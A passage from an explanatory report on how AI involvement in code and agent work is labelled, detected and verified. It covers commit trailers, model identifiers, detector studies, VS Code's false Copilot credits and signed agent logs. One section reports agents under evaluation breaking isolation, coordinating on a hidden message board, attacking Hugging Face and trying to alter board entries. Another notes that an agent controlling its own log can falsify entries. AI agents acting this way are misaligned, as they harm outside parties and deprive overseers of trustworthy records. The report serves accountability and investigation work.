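Contributors can skip headers that don't apply and add others. Spinellis thinks consistency within a project matters most.

He gives several reasons. The headers can help a company find the root cause of a problem that appears long after the code was written, find other problems with a similar cause, and work out whether AI is worth its cost. Teachers can use them to assess students' work on better evidence. Reviewers can use them to decide where to focus, because people and AI fail in different ways.

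The prompts help most in finding a cause. In Spinellis's example, the agent first added a space below a title, and the user then asked for more, so the agent raised it from 10 to 12 pixels. Anyone who later asks why the space is 12 pixels can see from the prompts that a person wanted it bigger and that the agent chose the number. The model's name doesn't help explain this, but it becomes useful when someone has found one fault and wants to look for others like it.

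Reviewers need less detail. Spinellis's last reason rests on a difference between people and AI, and a reviewer can tell which of the two to expect from the label "LLM". The Google comparison described earlier pooled all the AI code, so it supports labeling AI code but can't show whether one model needs closer watching than another.

Kernel maintainers mostly talked about what they need while reviewing a patch, whereas Spinellis also considers someone who finds a bug two years later, which explains much of the disagreement. Recording these fields also has more drawbacks for a public project, which can't easily check what thousands of strangers put in a header and keeps their text permanently. A company's harness can fill in the same fields automatically, and outsiders never see them. Spinellis also allows a project to store the headers in Git notes, which keeps commit messages short and would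 remove much of Brauner's objection.

The template has one line for the tool and one for the model, but Mara's commit contains work by three agents on at least two models. If she filled it in by hand, she would probably name the orchestrating agent's model, because she chose that one, and leave out the model that misread the log. The commit would include her own prompt, E1, but the prompt that matters for the wrong date is the one the orchestrating agent wrote for the first subagent. Headers for the whole commit are too coarse to show this, so the model and prompt need to be recorded with each session.

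Length is a fairly minor problem for the prompts people type. In Leith's project, discussed in the previous section, the developer gave a little over three instructions per commit. The agents' prompts and replies take up far more room, so a link to the stored session works better for those.

### What a model identifier fixes

A model identifier needs to be precise to be useful. Providers commonly offer a model under both a dated name, which refers to a particular version, and an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. If Mara's harness requests a model by its alias, the same name in her log in March and in June may refer to different versions.

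The kernel's old rule called for the model version, but its example, `claude-3-opus`, omits the date in the full identifier, `claude-3-opus-20240229`. Spinellis's example, "gpt-5.5 medium", also lacks a date, although "medium" usefully records the reasoning effort the user set.

Even a dated name may only identify the model that was requested, which may not be the one that answered. Some services route each request to one of several models, depending on how difficult it looks or how busy the servers are. A harness or provider may also fall back on another model when the first is overloaded or declines to answer. Suppose Mara's harness was set to use the small model for reading logs, but that model was unavailable for a minute and a larger one answered. The settings file would show the small model for E3, and anyone recalling that model's work would wrongly suspect E3.

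A harness can avoid this by logging the model named in each response. OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate fields for that model and the model requested. The harness should log the response model for every call, because a fallback may affect only one call in a long session.

| What the record contains | What a reader can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| `LLM` | A language model took part | Which one |
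| An alias | The model's general name | The version, if the provider has moved the alias |
| The dated version requested | Which version the harness meant to use | Whether another model answered |
| The dated version in the response | Which version answered, according to the provider | The settings, the instructions and any change to the provider's own software |

Teams that run an open model on their own machines can identify it more precisely by recording a hash of the model file. They should also record the software that runs the model, since a compressed copy can behave differently from the original.

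Recording the model, version and prompt doesn't make an answer repeatable. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the first subagent might read the same log correctly on a second try. Neither the original error nor one correct rerun would show how well the model generally handles dates. The identifier's main use is to group entries that might share a fault.

### Instructions and tools around the same model

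Two agents on the same version of the same model can behave quite differently. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, among other evidence, and concluded that many apparent model failures begin in the system around the model.

The first subagent's error could be one of these. The tool that displayed the log may have cut off long lines or squeezed the columns, so that "30 March" reached the model as "3 March". The model would then have copied its input correctly. A reviewer who knew only the model's name would blame the model and recheck its other work, while every agent using the same display tool, whatever its model, would keep getting dates wrong.

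At least three things besides the model can shape what an agent writes.

The system prompt is the text that a harness puts in front of the user's request, with rules about tone, tools and safety. The harness's makers may change it with any update. The harness's version number is enough to identify the prompt if it is part of the installed program, but if the harness downloads the prompt from a server, the log needs to include the text itself or a hash of it.

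Instruction files are text files in a project that tell agents how to work there, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Zarzycki found at least one of them in 6,006 of 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects (26.3%). The median set of instructions had 818 words, and people or agents had edited 81.8% of the sets after creating them. An agent that worked in March may have followed different rules from one that worked in June. Git already stores the old versions, so recording the commit the agent started from is enough to identify the instructions. This doesn't work for uncommitted changes or for personal instructions on Mara's own machine.

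Tools change too. A new version of the test runner might count timeouts as failures, which would change the count of 42 failures in E4 even if the service and the model stayed the same. Most tools can print their version, so the harness can log it when a session starts.

Christoph Hellwig (2026) made a related point in the kernel debate about Coccinelle, a tool that rewrites C programs according to a written pattern. When a developer changes code with it, Hellwig finds it helpful to see the script in the commit message but has no use for a tag with the tool's name. A prompt looks like the nearest equivalent for an AI agent, but it is a weaker one. Anyone can run the Coccinelle script again and get the same edits, so a reviewer can check a ten-line script instead of 500 changed lines. Running a prompt again may give different code, so the reviewer still has to read the result, although the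 prompt does show what somebody asked for.

Storing all of this with every entry would be wasteful, as most of it is the same from one entry to the next. A harness could save each distinct combination of system prompt, instruction files, settings and tool versions once, and give it a short identifier. Adding that identifier to each session's log would let a reviewer find every other session with the same setup.

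### An invented recall

Suppose that in September Mara's team learns that one version of the small model often misreads dates in logs. The team has accumulated 2,000 entries in the past six months. People and tools made 600, agents on the large model made 600, and the small model made 800 under a single alias. Of those 800, 240 came from the faulty version and 560 from its replacement. One entry in ten in each group states a date, and checking a date takes five minutes. All these numbers are invented.

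| What the record shows about each entry | Entries that could be affected | Those with a date | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the producer | 2,000 | 200 | 16 h 40 min |
| `LLM` or not | 1,400 | 140 | 11 h 40 min |
| The model's alias | 800 | 80 | 6 h 40 min |
| The exact version that responded | 240 | 24 | 2 h |

Recording the exact version saves 9 hours and 40 minutes compared with recording the kernel's new tag. The saving is modest for a team of this size, and it depends on somebody discovering a fault and telling the team, but the field is worth including because it takes no effort to fill in.

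A plain text search for dates narrows the list slightly more than filtering by version does. The search cuts any of the totals by a factor of ten, while the version cuts 2,000 to 240, a factor of about eight. Using both is best. But many faults leave nothing to search for. If the faulty version tended to leave out a security check, nobody could search for the missing lines, and the version would be the only quick way to narrow the list.

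Gaps in the field add work. If a quarter of the agents' entries lack a version, Mara has 18 dated entries marked with the faulty version and 35 more whose model is unidentified. She should check all 53, which takes almost four and a half hours. If she skips the unmarked ones, she will probably miss six entries from the faulty version.

She might not need the field if the provider announced the day the alias moved to the new version, because she could then use the alias and each entry's timestamp to split the 800 entries. This works if the move happened everywhere at once and no request fell back on another model, which the timestamps can't confirm.

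Each entry also needs its own model field. The wrong date first appears in E3, which came from the small model, but the sentence in the report is in E5, which the orchestrating agent wrote on the large model. A recall that listed only entries from the small model would find E3 but miss the report that people read. Mara would need the links described in the previous section to get from E3 to E5. If her team recorded only one model per commit, the search might miss this commit entirely.

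### What reviewers do with the label

There is some evidence that knowing an AI was involved changes how people work, though it concerns only whether code came from an AI. In a 2024 laboratory study, Ningzhi Tang and colleagues asked 28 developers to check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and told only some of them its source. Those who weren't told often failed to recognise it as AI code. Those who were told performed better and searched more, but reported a higher mental workload. The study is small and the assistant is long out of date. Today's agents may write code that is harder to recognise, which would make a label more useful, or code that needs less repair, which would make a label less useful.

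This fits what Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart described in the kernel debate. Both use the information to decide how to review a patch, and Pinchart also uses it to decide how soon to do so. Neither needs the model's name for that.

*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025), a much larger study of public reactions, analysed 14,300 commits from 7,393 GitHub projects, dated between 2023 and 2025. Commits that explicitly credited an AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than the others, and the tone of the comments stayed neutral. Kraishan reads this as curiosity, not hostility, but the additional comments are still extra work for a maintainer with little time.

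He found the commits by searching commit messages for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "ai generated", so nearly every commit in the sample mentions AI somehow. His finding that 95.2% of the commits involved AI is largely a result of this search and doesn't indicate how common AI use is on GitHub. He also compared commits that credit an AI outright with commits that mostly mention one more loosely, so the comparison can't measure the effect of adding a label to a commit that would otherwise have had none.

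Other features of the sample have the same effect. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the results for popular tools are incomplete. All the projects dated from before 2023 and had at least 100 stars, which excludes newer projects that people built with AI from the start. One search term, "cody", is the name of a coding assistant but also a common first name, though Kraishan filtered the results for false matches.

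Kraishan also found that the choice of tool predicted a commit's reception 20 to 30 times more strongly than explicit credit did. This may not be a reason to record the tool's name, because people who use different tools also work on different projects and have different habits, and Brown's doubt about operator skill applies here as well. Of the commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% credited it explicitly, against 9.0% for Copilot, probably in part because of what each tool adds by default. Testing whether reviewers react to the name itself would require showing them the same code under different names.

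Only people who disclose face extra scrutiny. In the kernel debate, one developer complained that maintainers can't prove that an unlabelled patch came from an LLM, so contributors who deny it avoid the scrutiny, while honest ones are penalized and "obviously they won't" go on disclosing. Another replied that maintainers will lose trust in a contributor they catch hiding it, who can then expect stricter review of later patches or outright rejection.

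## Missing labels, and inferring the producer afterwards

Contributors who don't disclose their AI use avoid the extra questions that honest contributors get, so some AI work will always be unlabeled. Anyone who relies on labels needs to know roughly how many are missing and whether a reviewer can identify the producer later from the work itself.

### How agents announce themselves

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that coding agents leave on GitHub. An agent may sign a commit as co-author or, less often, as author. It may include its name in the branch name, add a label to the pull request, or work from its own account. Many projects also contain instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which suggest that somebody set up an agent but don't show what it wrote.

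Different agents leave their labels in different places. In October 2025 a search of GitHub returned about 2.7 million matches for the email address in Claude Code's commit trailer, but only 305 for the Codex address. Codex appeared mostly in pull request labels (2.3 million matches) and branch names (2.1 million). These counts are rough, but someone who searched only commits would have concluded that hardly anyone used Codex.

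More than 40% of the projects with some trace of an agent had no trace in their commits. Some of these teams may have tried an agent once and dropped it. Others chose not to record the agent's involvement, and Robbes and colleagues found agent instruction files with a rule against ever signing a commit.

Whether a commit credits an agent also depends on settings. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code users can replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn off its attribution trailer. Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases of Visual Studio Code. A sudden fall in credited commits could therefore be due solely to a changed default.

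### AI work among pull requests counted as human

Many studies of coding agents draw on AIDev, a large collection of GitHub pull requests that includes a comparison set counted as human. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, checked 200 pull requests from that set. Simple rules sorted most of them. One researcher read the 26 unclear ones, then looked over 100 of the 200 on GitHub. In 11 of the 200 (5.5%), the pull request showed that an AI tool had written the code or the description, which the dataset had missed.

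The 5.5% figure is best read as a lower bound, because the check could find only AI work that left a trace. If a developer runs an agent on their own machine, removes the trailer and writes the description themselves, nothing on the pull request page distinguishes the result from handwritten code. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8% to 8.9%, but it covers only the sampling error from drawing these 200 pull requests, so the real share of AI-assisted work could be well above that range.

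Another 21% came from automation bots, mostly programs that update a project's dependencies. So about a quarter of the "human" set was not simply a person's work.

*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) searched the text of 6,618 pull requests in AIDev's human set and found explicit signs of AI authorship in 334 of them (5.0%). This is weak confirmation, since both checks used the same dataset, but it does show that some "missing" labels are present in the record. The contributors had disclosed their use of AI, and AIDev missed it because it classified pull requests by the account that submitted them. A better search would recover those labels.

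Records can also credit an agent with work a person did. In an earlier audit, Rahman and colleagues examined 325 merged pull requests that AIDev credits to agents. They judged that the agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% and that a person had done the work in 6.2%. The rest were unclear.

### Students who had to label every commit

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied a university course in which labels were compulsory. Eighteen pairs of students had a week to build an application with coding agents, for 30% of their grade. Every commit needed an `Agent:` trailer with the tool's name, or "none" for handwritten code, and a `Spec:` trailer pointing to the written specification behind the change.

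In the median project, 69% of commits had both trailers, and in three projects none did. The 69% figure slightly understates how well students followed the `Agent:` rule, because commits with only one trailer counted as failures. Still, these students had clear instructions and a grade at stake, and few volunteers on a public project have either.

The students also had to commit their specifications. Of the 277 they delivered, agents had committed 191, three were declared as written by a person, and 83 had no declared origin. An agent could still have written the undeclared ones. In one project, the saved prompts showed that an agent had generated all four undeclared specifications from a one-paragraph description. In another project, Codex was listed as the sole author of all ten commits, so nobody could tell which student had directed it.

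Asking people afterwards doesn't fill the gaps. Pinto and colleagues compared what 15 students claimed to have written with what they had declared in their commits, and found no relationship (a correlation of 0.02). Eleven of the 15 had never declared writing or editing anything by hand, yet their median claim was 20% of the code. One student with 46 commits claimed 55%, explaining that the ideas and structure came before the agent. That may be a fair account of who designed the program, but a reviewer can't use it to find out who produced a particular line.

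### Recognising an agent by its habits

If the label is missing, the work may still contain clues. AgenTag, the system that Ghaleb built, tries to name the agent behind a pull request from four kinds of evidence:

- the title and description;
- the commit messages;
- the code that the pull request adds;
- 53 measurements, such as message length, the number of files changed and the time of day, which he cut to 41 by removing near-duplicates.

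AgenTag learns to place pull requests by the same agent close together in an abstract space and assigns a new one to the agent whose typical position is nearest. The data came from AIDev and consisted of 33,580 pull requests by five agents, ranging from 21,793 by Codex to 458 by Claude Code.

Ghaleb first removed everything agents use to identify themselves, then restored it in steps. The F1 scores below use only the descriptions and commit messages. F1 combines the share of an agent's work that the system finds with the share of the system's attributions that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

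| Text available to AgenTag | Claude Code | Codex | All five, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-identification | 0.446 | 0.983 | 0.947 |
| Tool names restored | 0.467 | 0.984 | 0.951 |
| Links and template text restored as well | 0.503 | 0.988 | 0.961 |
| Trailers restored as well | 0.717 | 0.992 | 0.973 |

Codex is easy to recognise with or without its markers, because its commit messages are very short (a median of 35 characters). Copilot opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Recognising Claude Code depends far more on its trailer, and restoring the trailer raised its score from 0.503 to 0.717.

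That rise is partly circular. AIDev can identify Claude Code's pull requests only by the trailer, so all 458 have it, and AgenTag was partly detecting the same text that was used to label them. A plain text search for the trailer would do better, finding all 458 and only about 65 pull requests by other agents. AgenTag is therefore unnecessary when the trailer is present, and its score for Claude Code drops below 0.5 without it. The small number of examples probably also contributes to that low score.

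AgenTag can also separate agents' pull requests from people's, with an F1 score of 0.89. With only the title and description it scored 0.85, and 0.81 when Ghaleb tested it on projects outside its training data. These tests used equal numbers of AI and human pull requests, which makes the task easier than in most real projects.

### Commits with their signatures removed

Horikawa and colleagues tested detection under more realistic conditions. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub projects and identified the work of five agents by their signatures. They then hid the signatures and trained detectors to separate agents' commits from people's, testing each detector only on projects absent from its training data. Judging by the signatures, agents had written 5.9% of the test commits.

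The best detector, which looks at the words in the commit message and the code, had an AUC of 0.859. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random agent commit above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the threshold the researchers had chosen in advance, the detector caught only half of the agents' commits, and only 33.2% of its flags were right, compared with 5.9% for flagging at random. On a smaller sample, a recent language model, GPT-6 Sol, did about as well as the trained detectors.

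Some of those flags counted as wrong may have been correct. The researchers labelled any commit without a recognised signature as human, so detecting an undeclared agent commit would be scored as an error. They plan to inspect the highest-scoring "human" commits by hand.

Most of the signal came from the length of the commit message. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people in the same projects. Mara could unintentionally defeat a detector that relies on message length by typing a short commit message herself. Another detector, based on 32 measurements, had an AUC of 0.786 for Claude Code, but only 0.543 when the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same project and month.

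Detectors also transfer poorly to agents they have never seen. Horikawa and colleagues removed each agent in turn from the training data and tested on its commits:

| Agent missing from training | AUC from 32 measurements | AUC from words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 |

The word-based detector was best on familiar agents but barely beat chance on Claude Code. The other detector still ranked commits fairly well, but its threshold no longer fitted, so it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's 141,034 commits. Results for Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules were better, with AUCs of at least 0.893 from the 32 measurements, but they are based on few commits (only 75 for Devin).

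Agents that a detector was trained on also change. A detector trained on data from June 2025 and not updated had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip coincided with a drop in the share of Copilot commits that contained Copilot's standard template text.

### Naming the model from the code

A recall like the one Mara's team faced earlier requires knowing which model wrote the code, and some researchers try to infer this from the code alone. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four model families (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen) solve 2,869 programming puzzles in C, Go, Java and Python, producing 91,804 samples, half with comments and half without.

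The DCAN system turns each program into a list of numbers and estimates the part that solutions to the same puzzle share, whichever model wrote them. It subtracts that part and uses the remainder, which should reflect the model's style, to identify the model. On puzzles it hadn't seen, its average F1 score was 92.94% without comments and 98.38% with them. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. When Python was left out of the training data, DCAN named the right model for only 69.70% of Python programs without comments.

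These scores seem to conflict with the evidence from GitHub, where code was the weakest clue, probably because the tasks differed. DCAN compared complete answers to the same question, written from scratch. An agent in a real project changes a few lines in files that already have a style, and a formatter may then rewrite them. The formatter in E7 would erase some of the indentation differences that Guo and colleagues found between models.

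DCAN also had to choose one of four model families, so it would attribute code written by a person or a model from another family to one of those four. It doesn't distinguish versions within a family either, and the recall needed the exact version.

### Posting times on Moltbook

Timing is another possible clue to whether a person is directing an AI agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tests it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Many of these agents run on software that makes them check the site at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at a steady rhythm, while a person who prompts it at odd moments makes the rhythm irregular. The study measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. It treats a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy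 and one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting.

In *Form Without Function* (2026), 99 of the 100 most active accounts examined posted irregularly, with coefficients well above 0.7, so that rule would probably class many of them as human-prompted. But their median gaps between posts were under four minutes, and often under one, which the study takes as strong evidence of automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes one such account, which posted 6,224 comments in eleven days. Of the gaps between them, 48% were shorter than five seconds, and some long comments appeared thousandths of a second apart.

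Nobody can type a 600-character comment in a few milliseconds, so a program produced those comments, but a person may still have told it to start. Very short gaps between entries are good evidence that a program produced them. Irregular gaps are much weaker evidence that a person gave the instruction, because an agent that responds to other accounts would also post irregularly.

Timing could still help with session logs. In Leith's transcripts, the harness had logged automatic notifications as user messages, and a person is unlikely to have typed a "user" message that arrives the instant a task finishes. Timing can't help with Mara's commit, which has a single time for all nine entries.

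### What one flag is worth

Suppose AI wrote 20% of a team's entries, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 entries, it would flag 180 of the 200 that AI wrote and 40 of the other 800. About 82% of its 220 flags would therefore be correct.

The same detector does worse where AI work is rarer:

| Share of entries AI wrote | Right flags per 1,000 entries | Wrong flags per 1,000 entries | Share of flags that are right |
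|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 5.9% | 53 | 47 | 53% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The middle row uses the share of agent commits in Horikawa and colleagues' test. Their results imply that their best detector wrongly flagged about 6% of human commits, close to the 5% assumed here. But it caught only half of the agents' commits, so only a third of its flags were right.

A detector like this can still give a good estimate of how much AI work there is, as long as its error rates are known:

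share written by AI = (share flagged − wrong-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

In the first example the detector flags 22% of entries, so the estimate is (0.22 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 20%, which matches the true share. This works because the errors are predictable over many entries, but it fails if the detector's error rates change without anyone noticing. If an agent's new templates cut the catch rate to 45%, the detector would flag only 13% of entries and the formula would give about 9%. A manager might conclude that AI use had halved when it hadn't changed.

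None of this justifies blaming anyone for a single entry. Even at 82% precision, 40 of the 220 flagged entries were flagged wrongly, and the errors may not be spread evenly across writers. A detector that relies on long commit messages could repeatedly flag the same careful writer, so ten flags could all come from the same mistake. A high score isn't much more reliable. Among the 1% of commits that the detector based on measurements scored highest, only 31.6% had come from agents, going by their signatures.

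Horikawa and colleagues describe a case in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files, added 8,770 lines and had no agent's signature. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion, while more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. A detector's score could not settle that dispute, but the maintainer could reasonably decline to review a change of that size whoever wrote it.

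Detectors also can't assess most entries in the example record. They score whole commits or pull requests, so Mara's commit would get a single score covering every contributor's work. The subagent's misreading in E3 was never committed, so it would get no score.

### The argument that detection is the wrong method

Git AI's makers think companies should stop trying to detect AI code. They believe engineers at companies that have embraced AI aren't hiding anything and will happily mark AI code if it's easy, especially when the numbers help justify paying for tools they like. The agents' software already has a record of what it wrote, so a team only has to collect it. This is a strong argument inside a company that chooses its engineers' tools. A record made during the work can also attribute individual lines, which none of these detectors attempts.

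Declared labels are often missing, and not always because someone is hiding who or what produced the work. Students left them out even when the rules required them. Some companies forbid their staff to name the model, and some teams tell their agents not to sign. Git AI can't label work from before a team installed it, or work from outsiders who don't use it. When an entry has no label, inference is the only way to attribute it.

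Horikawa and colleagues built detectors, but they mostly agree with Git AI about the remedy. They recommend that maintainers who need to know what agents wrote require a commit trailer and have software check for it when work arrives, and that agents' makers store attribution in a form that survives later edits. Such a check would confirm that a label exists, but not that it is correct. They see detectors as a way to decide which commits to review first.

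Detection also depends on labels. AgenTag and the detectors by Horikawa and colleagues were trained on work that could be identified as an agent's, often only by a trailer. If contributors stopped declaring AI work, researchers would have much less data for training new detectors and would find it harder to tell when the old ones had stopped working.

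## Whether labels can be trusted, and who should write them

How far a reviewer should believe a label depends on who or what wrote it, and on what that writer could know. Mara's record has four candidates:

| Writer | What it can know | How its labels go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, by hand | What she asked for and what she checked | She forgets, or never learned that a subagent was involved |
| The agent, about itself | Whatever is in its instructions and context | It repeats an outdated name or guesses |
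| The editor or harness | Which program made each call or edit, and when | A bug or a changed setting mislabels many people's work at once |
| An independent service | What reached it, and when | It has no view of anything that happened earlier |

Some facts can only come from Mara. A harness can log that she had the report open for 40 seconds, but not whether she compared the date with the log. However, she is a poor source on who produced an entry, because she never saw the subagents at work.

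When an agent labels its own work, it can't inspect which version of its language model is running. It can repeat an identifier from its system prompt or training, but if that identifier is out of date, the label will be too. The orchestrating agent could record that it had delegated the log reading, because its own messages are in its context, but not that another model had answered in place of the usual one.

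The software around the agent therefore seems the natural choice to write the labels, and Git AI and Agent Trace both rely on it. But this approach can go wrong, as it did in spring 2026 with Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code).

### VS Code credits Copilot with people's work

VS Code's `git.addAICoAuthor` setting adds the trailer "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits that involve AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* (2026), the setting arrived in version 1.110 in March and was off by default. On 16 April, Microsoft merged a change of the default from `off` to `all`, without a release note. Anyone who had never changed the setting would now get the trailer.

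Part of the problem was that the `all` rule counted any use of AI, including the short completions an editor offers while someone types. In the forum thread *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, one user reported getting the trailer after autocomplete changed a single variable name. The user pointed out that, by this standard, every tool that reformats code should be a co-author too. In Mara's record, that would make the formatter in E7 a co-author of all 20 lines.

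VS Code also had a bug that credited Copilot on commits people had written without it, even when they had turned off the editor's AI features. Dmitriy Vasyura, the VS Code developer who approved the new default, wrote that the editor "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI", as quoted in TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. He said he would restore `off` as the default in version 1.119. It's FOSS reports that the fix does this and corrects the false detection.

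TechRadar traces the false credits to a change in March, but Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* and It's FOSS both report that the setting was off in March and that the default changed on 16 April. The feature therefore probably appeared in March, and the false credits became widespread later. The change was merged on 16 April, so each user would have got the new default after that, when they installed a release that contained it.

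Users couldn't catch the mistake in time, because VS Code added the trailer after they had finished the commit message. One developer deleted Copilot's draft message, wrote his own, committed, and still found Copilot listed as co-author. Removing the trailer means rewriting the commit. One user quoted by Windows Central worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their employer hadn't approved.

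MHRA's rule that a worker should countersign what a scribe wrote down would have helped here. An editor that labels a commit is a sort of scribe, so the person named on the commit should at least see the label before it becomes permanent.

Unlike the false credits, several of the errors listed in Git AI's changelog made AI code look human. Both kinds of error affect everyone who runs the same version, whereas people's omissions are scattered. Software errors are therefore more damaging but also easier to correct, provided the label includes the name, version and settings of the program that wrote it. The Copilot trailer includes none of these, so anyone who now counts Copilot's commits from those weeks can't separate the real credits from the false ones.

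### Agents that choose their own names

Labels that agents write about themselves had an unplanned test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board.

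The board didn't check who was posting, so the only name on a message was the one its writer had chosen. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived. To distinguish itself from the founder, it chose a different name, which also began with PHASEONE. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was a name, usually the later agent's.

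The founder also seems to have been wrong about its own role. When other agents began posting, it apparently concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time, although its own first message had drawn them in. This is one anecdote and doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes, but anyone who asked PHASEONE10841 who started the board would probably have got the wrong answer.

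To find out which run lay behind each name, the investigators compared two sets of records. One was a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and roughly 63,000 individual messages. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run. They drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had written each one:

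| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Most of the six came from stretches missing because a transcript had ended early or the agent's container, the closed environment it ran in, had been reset. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity between 7 and 13 July, and that the transcripts hold a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone doesn't quite support the first figure, because with one failure in 100, the true share could be as low as 94.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The second figure has some independent support, because a separate method suggested that resets had erased 3–4% of these agents' activity.

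The same kind of search had already exposed a much larger gap. On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. Tracing messages suggested that these held a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis at a larger scale, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and then supplied the fuller set. Finding this gap required a second record, which the board's users had produced for their own purposes, because reading the transcripts alone could not have revealed it.

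Some doubts remained. The AI agents that did the searching ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The searching agents also made errors that the investigators missed for some time. Some messages, probably a small minority, had gone through other channels. The investigators saw agents try to delete or change entries on the board, and although they never saw an attempt succeed, they couldn't rule it out. In over 7% of the transcripts, some logged entries did not match what had run, though the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

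### Rebuilding the time

Knowing which agent wrote a message left the question of when. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said that reconstructing them wasn't feasible in the time available. So the investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, for example by running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times in between by counting steps:

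estimated time = earlier known time + (steps since then ÷ steps between the two known times) × time between them

Suppose an agent saw a clock at 14:00 and again at 14:10, with 20 steps in between. The formula puts the fifth step at 14:02:30. It assumes every step takes equally long, so one slow test run at the start would make that estimate several minutes too early.

To check the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and compared the two. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times tend to cluster, so these tests mostly cover places where estimating is easy. The investigators warn that some times near the start or end of a transcript may be wrong by hours. OpenAI also supplied the correct times of 20 actions, and the estimates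 matched them to within seconds or a few minutes. So some system held the true times of at least those actions, but the transcripts lacked them.

A timestamp error of a few minutes hardly matters in a chart of a week's activity, but it matters a lot when working out who did something first. Wijk and colleagues found that at least three agents seemed to have made a discovery before the agent that announced it to the board, and they give inaccurate timestamps as one possible explanation.

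A harness could avoid most of this by recording the time of each entry as it happens, along with a number that goes up by one with each entry. Within a session, the numbers settle the order even if the clock is wrong. Mara's record has several sessions, so putting entries from different sessions in order would still require clocks that agree.

### What a digital signature proves

A shared board is an extreme case, but anyone who can edit an ordinary session log can also change its labels. A digital signature can reveal such changes. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign an entry, a program computes a hash of the entry's text and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the text, and the check fails if even one character has been changed.

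If the harness had signed E3, a valid signature would let a colleague be confident that nobody had changed the date since, but the date would still be wrong. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a proposed format for signed agent logs, says that a valid signature "does not guarantee the truthfulness" of a record. It also can't reveal changes made before signing.

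A signature also doesn't show who was using the key. If someone steals it, their forgeries look exactly like genuine records. Birkholz and colleagues say that an organisation should reject everything signed after the theft. But the dates in a record come from the signer, so a thief could backdate a forgery to before the theft. The rule works only if the time of signing comes from another source. A signer could also exploit this uncertainty to disown a genuine record by claiming that the key was stolen.

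A key identifies a writer only if it can be linked to a known person or program. Wijk and colleagues list cryptographic signing among the conventions on the agents' message board. If an agent had made its own key, its signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but not which run that was. Part 11 uses identity checks to link signatures to people. The equivalent for agents would be a register linking each key to a run, kept by whoever starts the agents.

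Signing each entry separately also doesn't reveal when a whole entry has been deleted, because the other signatures remain valid. The usual remedy is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry before signing it. Removing E4 would then leave E5 with the hash of a missing entry. This doesn't protect the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash.

### Why the key should belong to whatever executes the action

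If the orchestrating agent holds the key, it can sign the sentence "I ran the tests and 42 of 1,000 requests failed." The signature proves that the agent's key signed the sentence, but not that the tests ran. Birkholz and colleagues write more generally that an agent that controls its own recording "can omit or falsify entries".

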